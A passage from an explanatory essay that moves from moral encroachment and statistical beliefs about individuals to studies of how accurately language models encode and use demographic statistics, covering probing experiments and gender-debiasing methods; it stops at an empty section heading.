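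Their main example against this kind of harmony is a club that has employed many non-white people but has only ever admitted white members. Today its racist owner has an unexpected change of heart and admits Jacob, the first non-white member. Jerry, who saw the old policy in force yesterday, assumes that Jacob is on the staff and orders him to fetch a coat. Jerry knows that Jacob is not white and that the policy still applies unless the owner has suddenly changed, and he has good reason to believe that the owner has not. It follows logically that Jacob is on the staff.

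Jerry does not wrong Jacob by believing any of these premises, and people are normally justified in believing what they correctly deduce from things they know or justifiably believe. Jerry therefore seems justified in believing his conclusion. But if the woman at the Cosmos Club wronged Franklin by believing he was an attendant, Jerry presumably wrongs Jacob in the same way. In that case, a belief can be justified and still wrong the person it is about.

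Bolinger's account suggests the reply that Jerry may not have taken a reckless risk in believing what he did, because a strict rule is stronger evidence than a headcount. An exception to a strict rule needs a special explanation. Jerry's order would still be rude, but his belief would not wrong anyone. However, Jacob's experience is almost the same as Franklin's, and Jacob would probably resent it just as much. In *Varieties of moral encroachment* (2020), Bolinger also points out that different versions of the thesis address different problems and do not all face the same objections. The weaker thesis that stakes sometimes matter is consistent with this example, but it does not guarantee that morality and evidence agree.

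Goodsell and Hawthorne accept that people should sometimes not follow the evidence. If a madman will detonate a nuclear bomb unless someone avoids believing that he owns an even number of cars, that person should do whatever it takes to avoid the belief, even though the bomb has no bearing on how many cars he owns. But they think deliberately abandoning well-supported credences is rarely worth it, because people with distorted credences tend to make bad decisions even when they mean well.

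### When every option has a moral cost

Even treating Mary as a possible professor may not be morally neutral. Babic and Johnson King note that reluctance to think of women as administrative assistants can imply that the job is something to be ashamed of. In their later paper, they give a harder example. A student tells a professor that another student has sexually assaulted her. The professor knows that colleges in the state disciplined the accused student in 70 of 100 reported cases the previous year. The professor risks wronging an innocent person by believing the accusation, or a victim who came for help by doubting it. Suspending judgment also means not believing her. A rule that calls for more evidence whenever the stakes are high therefore gives the professor no clear guidance.

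*Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* considers beliefs based on race that seem easier to justify when more is at stake. Moral encroachment is therefore not simply a rule against using group statistics, and anyone who applies it has to decide which mistakes are worse.

The neighbour can accept these arguments about Mary without doubting the staff records. Babic and Johnson King distinguish accepting a statistic from drawing a conclusion about an individual, and argue that people may have a moral duty to accept the statistic. For example, people cannot address the causes of high incarceration rates among African Americans if they refuse to learn what the rates are. Accepting that 80% of the university's female employees are assistants is different from having a credence of 0.8 that Mary is one, and both are different from treating her job as settled. The neighbour can use the statistic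 to criticise the university's hiring and still ask Mary what she does.

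## How well language models know demographic statistics

Mary's neighbour could look up the share of assistants in the staff records, but a language model usually has to rely on what it retained from its training text. Arguments about judging people by accurate statistics therefore apply to a model only if what it retained is accurate. Researchers have been testing this for about ten years, and their results depend heavily on how they question the model.

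### Word associations and job completions

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted the Implicit Association Test to word embeddings. The original test measures how quickly people sort words, on the assumption that they are faster when the concepts they have to pair seem alike. The researchers instead measured how close the words' vectors were in GloVe, a set of embeddings trained on web text. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50 out of a possible 2. Names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. Similar measurements recovered the share of women in various occupations and how often men and women have a particular first name.

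The vectors therefore hold prejudices and facts in the same form. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that people can identify prejudice only by its harmful consequences, so no algorithm could remove it without knowledge of the society. Labour statistics can at least show whether an association with an occupation is accurate, but no statistic could do the same for a name's association with pleasantness.

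GPT-2 can complete sentences, which allows a more direct comparison with official figures. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) had a small version of GPT-2 complete "The woman works as a" and "The man works as a" 7,000 times each, along with many variants that mentioned ethnicity, religion or another characteristic. They matched 44 of the most frequent jobs with American labour data for 2019.

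The completions put the jobs in roughly the right order by women's share. Kendall's tau, the share of job pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.63, so about four in five pairs were right. The errors were mostly towards an equal split. Women's share was 8.7 percentage points too high on average in jobs where they hold less than a quarter of the positions, and 6.5 points too low where they hold more than three quarters. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may write more about exceptions, such as men who work as nurses.

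GPT-2 was much less accurate about how many women do each job. The five jobs it gave women most often accounted for 41% of the women it generated, whereas the top five account for 17% of women in the American workforce. It made 11% of the women nurses, when the true figure is about 4%. A model can make this mistake and still get the share of women among nurses right. If it tripled the percentage of women and the percentage of men who are nurses in the example workforce, 10.6% of women and 1.4% of men would be nurses, and 88% of nurses would still be women.

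Some other associations were also far too strong. GPT-2 put the share of Buddhist men who are monks at 4%, which would require an average of more than 70 monks at each of the roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres and monasteries in the United States.

### Whether the doctor or the nurse was late

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) tested four models on sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", in which either person could have been late. The models' answers mentioned this ambiguity only 5% of the time. The models were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". When the sentences included names, as in "John, the doctor, phoned Mary, the nurse", the models chose the person whose name matched the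 pronoun at least 97% of the time, even when the jobs didn't fit the stereotype.

Kotek and colleagues compared the models' choices with official employment figures and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. For "he", Kendall's tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the official figures. For "she", the values were almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.46. They conclude that the models reflect people's beliefs more closely than the facts, and that they exaggerate stereotypes about women's jobs even beyond those beliefs. However, they had used the ratings to select the jobs, which may have biased the comparison in the ratings' favour.

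A model could also make very stereotyped choices even if its statistics were exactly right. Suppose that women are 88% of nurses and 42% of doctors, and that nothing else in the sentence shows who was late. "She" then refers to the nurse 68% of the time, and "he" refers to the doctor 83% of the time. A model that always gives the likelier answer will choose the nurse for every "she" and the doctor for every "he". The four models gave the same answer on all three attempts 90% of the time, so they may have been doing something like this, but that would not explain why the exaggeration appeared only for women's jobs.

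### Ten national datasets

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of statistics in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*. They built 169 tasks from ten American datasets on subjects such as income, diabetes, drug use, political views, university degrees and arrests. In 75 of the tasks, the question depends on one characteristic, for example whether people of a given age own their home. The other 94 combine two to five characteristics, such as age, sex and income.

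In one task, Plečko and colleagues ask a language model whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. For age 16, the prompt labels "yes" as A and "no" as B. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1% to A as the next word and 3% to B, with the rest going to other words. The researchers use only the probabilities of A and B, so the model's figure for "yes" is 1 out of 4, or 25%. They repeat the question with the labels swapped and average the results, because some models favour a particular letter.

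Suppose the survey's true figure is 15%. The model is then 10 percentage points too high on "yes" and 10 too low on "no", a total distance of 20. Someone who guessed 50% for each answer would have a distance of 70. Apart from an allowance for sampling error in the survey, the score is:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ guesser's distance)

The model scores 100 × (1 − 20 ÷ 70), or 71. For a whole task, the distances are averaged over all ages, weighted by the number of people of each age. A score of 100 means the model's figures are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and anything worse than guessing counts as 0.

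The 94 tasks with several characteristics all have yes-or-no answers, so the model also has to do better than always guessing 0% if most people lack the trait, or 100% if most have it. In the marijuana example, always guessing 0% gives a distance of only 30, so the same model would score 33 instead of 71.

With this method, the best model averaged 22 on questions with one characteristic and 17 on questions with several. (A May 2025 version of the study gave 28 and 17.) These results are poor, but a model can score low even when its estimate is nearly right. If 45% of people have a trait, an estimate of 51% is only 6 points off but scores 0, because a guess of 50% is closer.

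The score also cannot distinguish errors about the overall level from errors about the difference between groups. Suppose that a trait occurs in 10% of one group and 30% of another, and that the groups are equally large:

| Answers for the two groups | Average distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | 40 | 0 |
| 20% and 20% | 20 | 50 |
| 30% and 50% | 40 | 0 |
| 15% and 35% | 10 | 75 |

Giving the overall average of 20% for both groups scores 50, while getting the 20-point difference between them right but putting both figures 20 points too high scores 0. Plečko and colleagues calculated that giving the correct overall average for everyone would score 46 on the questions with several characteristics. None of the models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, scored that high. The models' other errors outweighed whatever they had learned about differences between groups.

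### Possible reasons for the low scores

The models did best on arrests by type of crime, census questions, degrees by sex, and the sex and race of workers in each occupation. The government publishes the exact tables online for all of these except the census questions. In the May version, Plečko and colleagues guessed that these tables were in the models' training data. They later checked whether two of the models had memorised questions, which those models should then have answered both confidently and accurately, and found no sign of it. But a model can learn a figure from a table, or from an article that quotes it, without having been trained on the question.

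Training models to avoid bias does not seem to be the main cause of their errors. Most models did only slightly worse on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race than on the other 51. Models with further training as assistants did as well as or better than the versions that had only learned to predict text.

Plečko and colleagues also tried to teach the statistics to two small models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 2,500 short stories about people drawn at random from the drug survey, such as a 22-year-old bookstore worker who had never used marijuana, and another 2,500 based on a health survey. Learning to predict these stories should move a model towards the frequencies in the surveys. The results were inconsistent, and when the models were asked for percentages on questions with several characteristics, neither improved on any task. A larger set of stories might work better, since 2,500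 contain few people with any particular combination of age, sex, race and education.

Web search did not help GPT-4.1 in the one test reported. The model had scored 0 on 11 tasks, eight of them about marijuana, and it still scored 0 on all of them when it could search. These were its worst tasks, and official websites rarely publish tables for combinations such as marijuana use by education and race. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether search helps with simpler figures, such as the share of nurses who are women.

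### Asking for an answer or for a percentage

A model that has learned that 88% of nurses are women may still answer "female" to "What is the sex of a nurse?" because that is the likelier answer, which is a sensible way to read the question. But if the model puts all its probability on "female", its distance from the truth is 24, and it scores 68. If it does the same for a job in which 60% of workers are women, its distance is 80, against 20 for a 50/50 guess, and it scores 0. The benchmark's main method therefore penalises this way of answering most in jobs with nearly equal numbers of men and women.

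Plečko and colleagues checked for this by asking models for the percentage directly, with 22 options to choose from (0%, 100% and twenty brackets of five percentage points). On questions with several characteristics, the average score rose from 17 to 33 for Microsoft's Phi-4, from 13 to 33 for Google's Gemma3 27B, and from 7 to 27 for Meta's Llama3 70B. The smaller Llama3 8B did worse. On questions with one characteristic, the best score rose from 22 to 41. So the percentages the models reported were often considerably more accurate than the probabilities they gave to individual answers. They were still not good, since a score of 33 is well below the 46 that a model would get by knowing only the overall average.

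Other experiments separate the two abilities more cleanly by telling the model the correct probability. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), researchers asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability. As that probability rose, every model switched abruptly from one answer to the other instead of changing the mix gradually. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes a model that was good at recognising which probability had produced a set of 100 computer-generated coin flips, but produced too many ones when it generated flips itself. A model with this weakness could know exactly what share of nurses are men and still almost never write about a male nurse.

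Models also make errors when they sample quantities such as height. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), the prompt specified a standard deviation of 10 cm for height, but every model produced heights with a standard deviation of only about 1 to 6 cm. Too small a spread can exaggerate the difference between groups even when both averages are correct. Suppose that two groups differ by 10 cm on average. A random member of the shorter group is taller than a random member of the taller group 24% of the time if the standard deviation within each group is 10 cm, but less than 1% of the time if it is 3 cm.

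The people language models invent can also differ from the real population for reasons that have little to do with models choosing the likeliest answer. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared workers invented by four models in 41 occupations with American labour data. On average, the share of white workers was about 31 percentage points too low and the share of Black workers 9 points too low, while the Hispanic and Asian shares were 17 and 12 points too high. White people are the largest group in most American occupations, so a model that always chose the likeliest race would have made too many workers white. Training models to depict more diverse people might explain why they invented too few white workers, but not why they invented almost no Black workers in many occupations. Among housekeepers, the Hispanic share was about 48 points too high, which looks more like an ordinary stereotype.

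### Newer models

Newer models still have difficulty with sampling. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models understood the distributions they were asked to sample from but failed to follow them, and that the problem remained in larger and more advanced models, including Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Changing only the order of the options in the prompt changed which ones a model tended to pick.

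The direction of models' errors about women's share of each job has changed more than their ranking of jobs by that share, which has stayed fairly stable. GPT-2 leaned towards equality, while the models from 2023 leaned towards stereotypes about women's work. In Gadhia and colleagues' study of OLMo 3, the base model overrepresented women relative to official figures in nearly all of 84 occupations, and later training stages raised women's share further. The tasks differed, so these results don't establish a clear trend.

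The evidence about stated percentages is older. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were released in April 2025, and much more capable models have come out since, so the scores of those two are a poor guide to what the best models know now. A current model that can find and analyse a survey's raw data might do far better than GPT-4.1 did with web search.

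## The difference between encoding a group difference and using it

Plečko and colleagues found that the percentages several models stated were more accurate than those implied by the probabilities of their answers. A model's output can therefore understate what it learned about groups in training. Researchers can use probes to look for this information in the model's representations, but a probe can also find information that never affects an answer.

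### How researchers run a probing study

Researchers fit a probe to the vectors from some of their labelled sentences and measure its accuracy on the rest. To look for a person's gender, they might save the vector for the last word of each sentence at one layer. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "woman" if the total is above a cutoff. Fitting it means adjusting the weights until its predictions match the labels as often as possible. The researchers then repeat this at other layers to find where the probe is most accurate.

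A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. If 88% of the people in the data are women, a probe that always predicts "woman" is right 88% of the time, so 90% accuracy would be weak evidence that the model's representations encode gender.

Even a much higher score can mislead, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. If the training sentences include many nurses labelled as women, the probe can learn to recognise the word "nurse" and predict "woman", whether or not the model connects the two. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict the labels from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising each word's label. A more complex, nonlinear probe identified parts of speech with 97.3%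 accuracy, but it also got 92.8% of the random labels right. A linear probe was nearly as good at parts of speech (97.2%) and much worse at random labels (71.2%), so its accuracy on parts of speech is better evidence of what ELMo encodes.

The check is imperfect because accuracy on random labels depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy fell substantially when the vectors came from a random model. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses another safeguard, testing the probe only on words that were absent from its training. A gender probe trained on sentences about nurses and carpenters would then be tested on sentences about dietitians and pastors.

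None of this shows that the model uses the information. The researchers chose the probe's weights, and the model's later layers have different weights and may not use what the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early Google model, used particular information by removing it. They fitted a linear probe, deleted the part of the vectors it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always giving the most common answer. They then had BERT predict words from what was left.

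Removing information about detailed parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 12%. Removing the same amount of information at random cut it only to 56%, so more than half of the drop came from losing parts of speech. A probe identified where phrases began with 85% accuracy, against a baseline of 59%, yet removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT depended on the property.

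BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since this experiment altered only the last one. A removal can also be incomplete. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), researchers tried to remove the correct answers to a reasoning task from a model's vectors, and the model still answered about as well as before. The vectors probably held the same information in several forms. (A later section covers erasure methods and their costs.)

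### Comparing distances between groups

In the Mistral-7B experiment from the first section, Robbani compared distances between groups in a survey with distances between the same groups inside the model.

Suppose that 80% of group A, 70% of group B and 30% of group C answer "yes" to a survey question. The distance between two groups is the difference between their percentages. Researchers then give two models a sentence about each group and measure how far apart the resulting vectors are:

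| Pair | Survey distance | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B and C | 40 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| A and C | 50 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The units differ, so the comparison uses only the order of the distances. Model 1 has all three pairs in the same order as the survey, which gives a rank correlation of 1. Model 2 swaps the two larger distances, which gives 0.5.

The method tests whether a model places similar groups close together, so a correlation of 1 would not show that the model has the groups' opinions right. If a model treated the shares as 20%, 30% and 70%, the distances would be the same as in the survey, but the model would have every group's majority view backwards.

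Robbani applied it to answers to 1,494 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Each of the 169 groups combined two attributes. For questions with more than two ordered answers, the distance also accounted for how far apart the answers were on the scale. Robbani then described each group in four differently worded prompts and recorded vectors at 1,089 places in Mistral-7B. Of these, 1,024 were attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one.

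With so many heads to choose from, one will match the survey fairly well by chance. When Robbani shuffled the survey groups, the best head could still reach a correlation of about 0.34 to 0.46. To correct for this, Robbani chose the best head using some of the groups or prompts and scored it on the others. The table shows the range of corrected correlations from two such methods.

The next column is for a single head in layer 11, which matched the survey to some extent for all six combinations of attributes. It gives the head's correlation with the survey as a share of the highest correlation one could expect, which is below 1 because surveys have sampling error and the model's distances vary with the wording of the prompt. The last column shows how much the model's predicted answers changed when Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, as a percentage of the answers' total error.

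| Attributes | Corrected correlation | Share of maximum, one head | Effect of swapping identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 74% | 2.6% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 70% | 1.0% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 68% | 1.6% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 69% | 3.6% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 53% | 9.2% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 39% | 1.2% |

The combinations that include race had the lowest correlations, and those correlations also varied more with the wording of the prompt. Three versions of another 8-billion-parameter model showed much the same pattern, and in all three the result for race and religion could have been due to chance.

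Some of the match comes from the group names themselves. Income brackets and levels of education have a natural order, and a small text model that compared only the group names reached a correlation of 0.64 with the survey for education and income. After Robbani adjusted for this, the layer 11 head's correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35. For age and party, it stayed much higher, at 0.59.

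The arrangement also weakened when the prompt contained a survey question. The correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income, and from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party. Much of the structure that Robbani found is therefore missing when the model has to answer.

### Whether the answers depend on the group

To test whether the model used the information, Robbani had it answer survey questions on behalf of a group and read its predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters. Robbani then replaced the group with another and measured how much closer the predictions came to the new group's real answers. On average, they came 0.004 closer, compared with a total error of about 0.37, which is the source of the figure of under 2%. The percentages in the table come from a different set of questions and average 3.2%.

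Dividing by the total error understates the response, because much of the error has nothing to do with groups. A model that is wrong about what Americans in general think will have a large error even if it gets every difference between groups right. In one example, the real gap between adults under 30 and those aged 50 to 64 was 11 percentage points. Swapping the identity moved the prediction by 1.7 points, or 15% of the gap, which is still a weak response.

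It may be stronger when a model answers in another form. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) avoids answer letters because their probabilities depend partly on the order of the options. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that the percentages a model states for a group roughly follow the distribution of human opinion, while its letter probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer. Robbani tested only letters and acknowledges that the result may not hold for free text.

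After further training as an assistant, Mistral-7B's predictions still moved by only 3.9% of their error when the identity was swapped. The small differences between groups became more accurate, since the prediction for a group was closer to that group's answers than to another group's in 64% of pairs. But the average error in predicting a group's answers rose from 0.37 to 0.66.

Robbani also intervened inside the model by replacing the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, at the word that gave the person's identity, with those from a prompt about another group. If the model uses the information in those outputs, its predictions should move towards the other group's answers. In layer 11, they clearly did so only for the combination of race and ideology, where the intervention had 42% of the effect of replacing the whole identity in the prompt. That combination had one of the lowest correlations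 with the survey. Education and income had one of the highest, but no layer had a convincing effect for them.

Replacing only the head that matched the survey for all six combinations never reliably moved the predictions in the right direction. For race and religion, it moved them away from the truth. Adjusting the component with the most accurate information may therefore fail to correct a model, or even make its predictions worse.

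The interventions covered only 12 pairs of groups for each combination, so they could easily have missed moderate effects. Nearly all of them changed one layer at a time, which would miss information the model uses but stores in several layers at once.

### What a probe adds to the model's answers

The probe from the first section used only the layer 11 head and came 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. A simple comparison casts doubt on whether this means the model encoded the groups' opinions without expressing them in its answers. Robbani predicted each group's answers by averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question, which ignores the group's identity. The table gives the average distance from the survey, where lower is better.

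| Prediction for age and party | Distance from survey |
|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 0.300 |
| Best probe | 0.211 |
| Average of the other groups | 0.133 |

The probe's training data also included other groups' answers to the same questions, so it could have learned how people usually answer each question, a problem of the kind Hewitt and Liang warned about. Its predictions fit this explanation. Robbani ranked the groups on each question, such as by how likely they were to agree, and the ranking from the probe on that head had a correlation of between −0.05 and 0.07 with the real one. The model's own answers did slightly better, at 0.06 to 0.11, but the correlation could have exceeded 0.8 if sampling error were the only limit. The probe therefore improved the prediction for the average American but was almost no help in predicting which groups agreed more than others.

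Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026), in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained probes to predict how 22 American demographic groups would answer survey questions, and the probes' predictions matched the real answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own predictions. According to an online summary, the models included Mistral-7B, and the researchers scored the probes on questions left out of training. If so, the probes cannot simply have memorised the usual answer to each question.

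Jahanparast and colleagues found that the information appears in the middle layers. They traced the gap to the model's last step, which converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next word. A model can therefore carry useful information through every layer and lose it when choosing an answer letter. However, the researchers scored each group's predictions separately, so a probe that predicts general public opinion well would score well even if it missed most of the differences between groups.

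They have better evidence about groups from another experiment, in which they found patterns of activity in the attention heads that respond selectively to particular groups. Changing these patterns moved the model's answers towards or away from those groups' answers. Robbani's results are compatible with this, because a strong artificial change can have an effect that the model's ordinary activity does not. The experiment shows that identity can affect the model's answers, while swapping identities in the prompt measures how much it ordinarily does.

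### Who a model treats as competent

Survey prompts instruct a model to answer on behalf of a group. In everyday use, people mention their group while asking for something else, and a model might then adjust its answer to its estimate of how much they know. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied this possibility in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

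The researchers began with sentences that an expert might write, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others that a novice might write, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They averaged each model's vectors for each set and subtracted the novice average from the expert one. This gave a direction in the model's internal space that runs from novice to expert. A prompt's expertise score measures how far its vector lies along that direction.

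They then gave the models 2,000 work questions from 20 occupations, each followed by a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and used sentence length, syllables and uncommon words to measure how hard the answers were to read. To check that the direction mattered, they added it to the vectors in a middle layer while the model answered, which made the answers harder to read. Subtracting it made them easier to read. Scores were also higher when users said they worked in the field of the question than when they named an unrelated job.

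Mentioning race or gender changed the expertise scores but changed the difficulty of the answers little. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, so the differences did not follow a single familiar stereotype. The evidence for them is not entirely consistent, because the caption to the main chart reports no significant differences by race or gender.

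In all three models, users who described themselves as "high income" tended to get more complex answers than those who wrote "low income". This gap appeared with the training that turned the models into assistants. In Gemma-2-9B, low-income users had high expertise scores, so their simpler answers probably came from something other than the direction that Fuentes and Mueller measured. Perhaps the model associates low income with a preference for plain language. Correcting the expertise score in that model might therefore not change the difference in its answers.

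Age and education affected both measures, as expected. Adults scored higher than children in all three models, and in two of them graduates scored higher than people who had never attended college.

Fuentes and Mueller count any effect of race, gender or income as bias, because these attributes give no information about competence once a person's occupation and education are known. But a user who writes only "I'm a woman" has stated neither. In the example workforce from the first section, women are seven times as likely as men to be nurses, so gender is some evidence of whether a person asking about nursing is a nurse. A difference in the scores could therefore reflect an accurate base rate. The prompts that also state an occupation are a fairer test, since once we know that someone is a developer, their gender or income should tell us little more about their knowledge of programming.

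Stating a relevant occupation raised the expertise scores of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and narrowed the gaps between demographic groups. In Gemma-2-9B it often had the opposite effect. Differences in reading level generally shrank too. So evidence about the individual reduced the models' reliance on group membership, but not consistently across models.

The researchers also gave the models 111 CVs for an information technology job, with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Altering the vectors along the expertise direction had large effects on hiring:

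| Model | Direction subtracted | Unaltered | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The unaltered models hired all four groups at similar rates. Fuentes and Mueller say that the internal signals behind hiring differed between groups, but their detailed results report no significant differences in expertise scores either. For Gemma-2-9B, the group averages ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3. The hiring task is therefore poor evidence of hidden bias in the models. It is also only moderately good evidence that there was none, because each group had 111 CVs and the margin of error for Gemma-2-2B was about nine percentage points.

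A model's response to an artificial change can be a misleading guide to its ordinary behaviour. Adding the expertise direction to Llama-3-8B made it hire more people, but without that change, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it hired. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that it relied more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork.

### When to change the information and when to change its use

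The right response depends on whether the information is accurate and whether the model uses it. Mistral-7B's arrangement of groups by education and income matches the survey fairly well but barely affects its answers. Deleting this information would do little to make the answers fairer, and it might make the model less useful to a researcher who later wants to know how opinions vary with income. But leaving it is safe only as long as the model doesn't use it. Further training could lead the model to use it, so developers would need to repeat the identity swap after each round.

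Inaccurate information is a more urgent problem when a model uses it, because it can affect people now. The closest example here is race and ideology, where Mistral-7B's answers change most with a person's identity although its arrangement of the groups fits the survey poorly. Some of those answers may still be right. The prediction for a group was closer to that group's own answers than to another group's in 62% of pairs, the best result for any combination in the version without assistant training. A developer should therefore check whether the predictions are wrong before reducing the model's reliance on this information. If they are, more accurate information might help as much as weaker reliance.

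A model may also use information in one task and not in another, as with the users whose income affected how complex their answers were. An employer who finds that a model treats CVs equally has little reason to assume it will also explain a technical problem equally well to rich and poor customers. Probing can suggest which attributes to test, but outputs need to be compared separately for each task, with and without the evidence about the individual that ought to make the group irrelevant.

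## Whether models store gender facts and gender stereotypes separately

A developer may want to stop a model from assuming that a nurse is a woman without weakening its link between "sister" and "she". This is possible only if different components produce the two links. Otherwise, weakening one will weaken the other.

### Early attempts to pull them apart

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, tried to remove stereotyped links between jobs and gender from two versions of BERT and a similar model, ELECTRA. These models fill in a hidden word in a sentence. One test sentence was "[noun] examined the farmer for injuries because [pronoun] was caring". When the noun is "nurse" and the pronoun is hidden, the model's prediction shows how strongly the job pushes it towards "she". When the pronoun is "she" and the noun is hidden, the prediction shows how the model uses gender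 stated in the text, which the paper calls factual gender.

They fitted a probe that rewrites the model's vectors in new coordinates and learns which coordinates encode the job's gender stereotype and which encode the pronoun's gender. The stereotype took up only 18 to 80 coordinates, out of 256 to 1,024. They then deleted either all of the stereotype coordinates or all except those that mattered more for the pronoun's gender.

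In the larger BERT, deleting them all in the top four layers reduced the typical pull of 104 neutral nouns, mostly jobs, by 42%, and the pull of words like "queen" and "policeman" by 79%. The sparing version did better on both counts. It reduced the pull of the neutral nouns by 68% and that of the gendered words by 54%, though this still removed more than half of a link that holds by definition.

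The sparing version had mixed effects on longer texts in which a person's name usually reveals the missing pronoun. In the larger BERT, accuracy fell from 80% to 75% when the researchers edited one layer, but stayed at 80% when they edited four. Editing one layer raised accuracy from 65% to 70% in ELECTRA and reduced it from 73% to 66% in the smaller BERT. The smaller BERT may also have had little bias to remove, since *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) repeated the original measurement and judged the bias small.

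*DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) tests for this kind of damage with 2,506 sentences, mostly from Wikipedia, each with one gendered word hidden. In 984 of them, something else in the sentence reveals the gender, and in the other 1,522 nothing does. A model scores well on the first group if it strongly favours one gender, and on the second if it favours neither. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. A model that always gave both genders equal probability would score 0 on the first group and 100 on the second, so its combined score would be 0.

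A human scored 94 and the best model 70. The table shows what three debiasing methods did to the smaller BERT.

| Version | Gender stated | Gender not stated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| Trained on text with gendered words swapped | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| Trained with more random switching-off of units | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Trained to equalise answers to biased prompts | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 |

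The last method looks best when judged only on sentences without a stated gender. However, the score for sentences with a stated gender measures the size of the gap between the two genders, regardless of which is ahead, so a confident wrong answer counts as much as a confident right one. Zakizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to lost confidence.

### Dual Debiasing

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) applied the idea to Meta's larger Llama models and directly edited the weights of the feed-forward layers, which process each word's vector separately.

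They ran prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" with 219 job names, and then with 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", to measure how strongly each direction in a layer's output varied with stereotyped gender and with factual gender. They then used a form of LEACE to erase the directions linked to the stereotype, but kept those that carried factual gender far more strongly. They prove that erasing the stereotype would leave factual gender intact if the two signals were independent and lay in separate directions. They do not expect the signals to be independent in real models.

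Their measurements support that doubt. In each edited layer of Llama 2 13B, the method erased between 304 and 782 directions and kept between 12 and 22. This removed about 99% of the layer's covariance with the stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of its covariance with factual gender. Factual gender was concentrated in a few strong directions, while the stereotype was spread weakly across many.

A word's stereotyped gender and its factual gender can each influence whether the model chooses "he" or "she". The table shows how far each estimated influence fell, with and without the sparing step.

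| Model | Stereotype, no sparing | Factual, no sparing | Stereotype, sparing | Factual, sparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60% | 51% | 51% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 53% | 47% | 37% |

Sparing noticeably improved the trade-off only in Llama 2 13B. In the other two models, it mostly removed less of both. General ability declined only slightly, with accuracy on two sets of reasoning questions falling by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

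Translation is a harder test, because many languages mark gender on the job title. A German translator has to choose between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for "the doctor". Limisiewicz and colleagues edited a translation model based on Llama 2 and measured the gap in accuracy between jobs that fitted the stereotype and jobs that went against it. The gap shrank from 30.5 to 22.6 points in German and from 26.3 to 18.0 in Czech, with a small loss of translation quality.

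But in Czech, the accuracy gap between male and female workers grew from 2.1 to 14.6 points, probably because the edit had weakened the cues that determine when the model uses a feminine title. Leaving more directions out of the edit reduced this gap to 7.2 points but widened the stereotype gap to 22.4. A developer could therefore choose how to balance the two errors but could not eliminate both.

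### Tracing the predictions in GKnow

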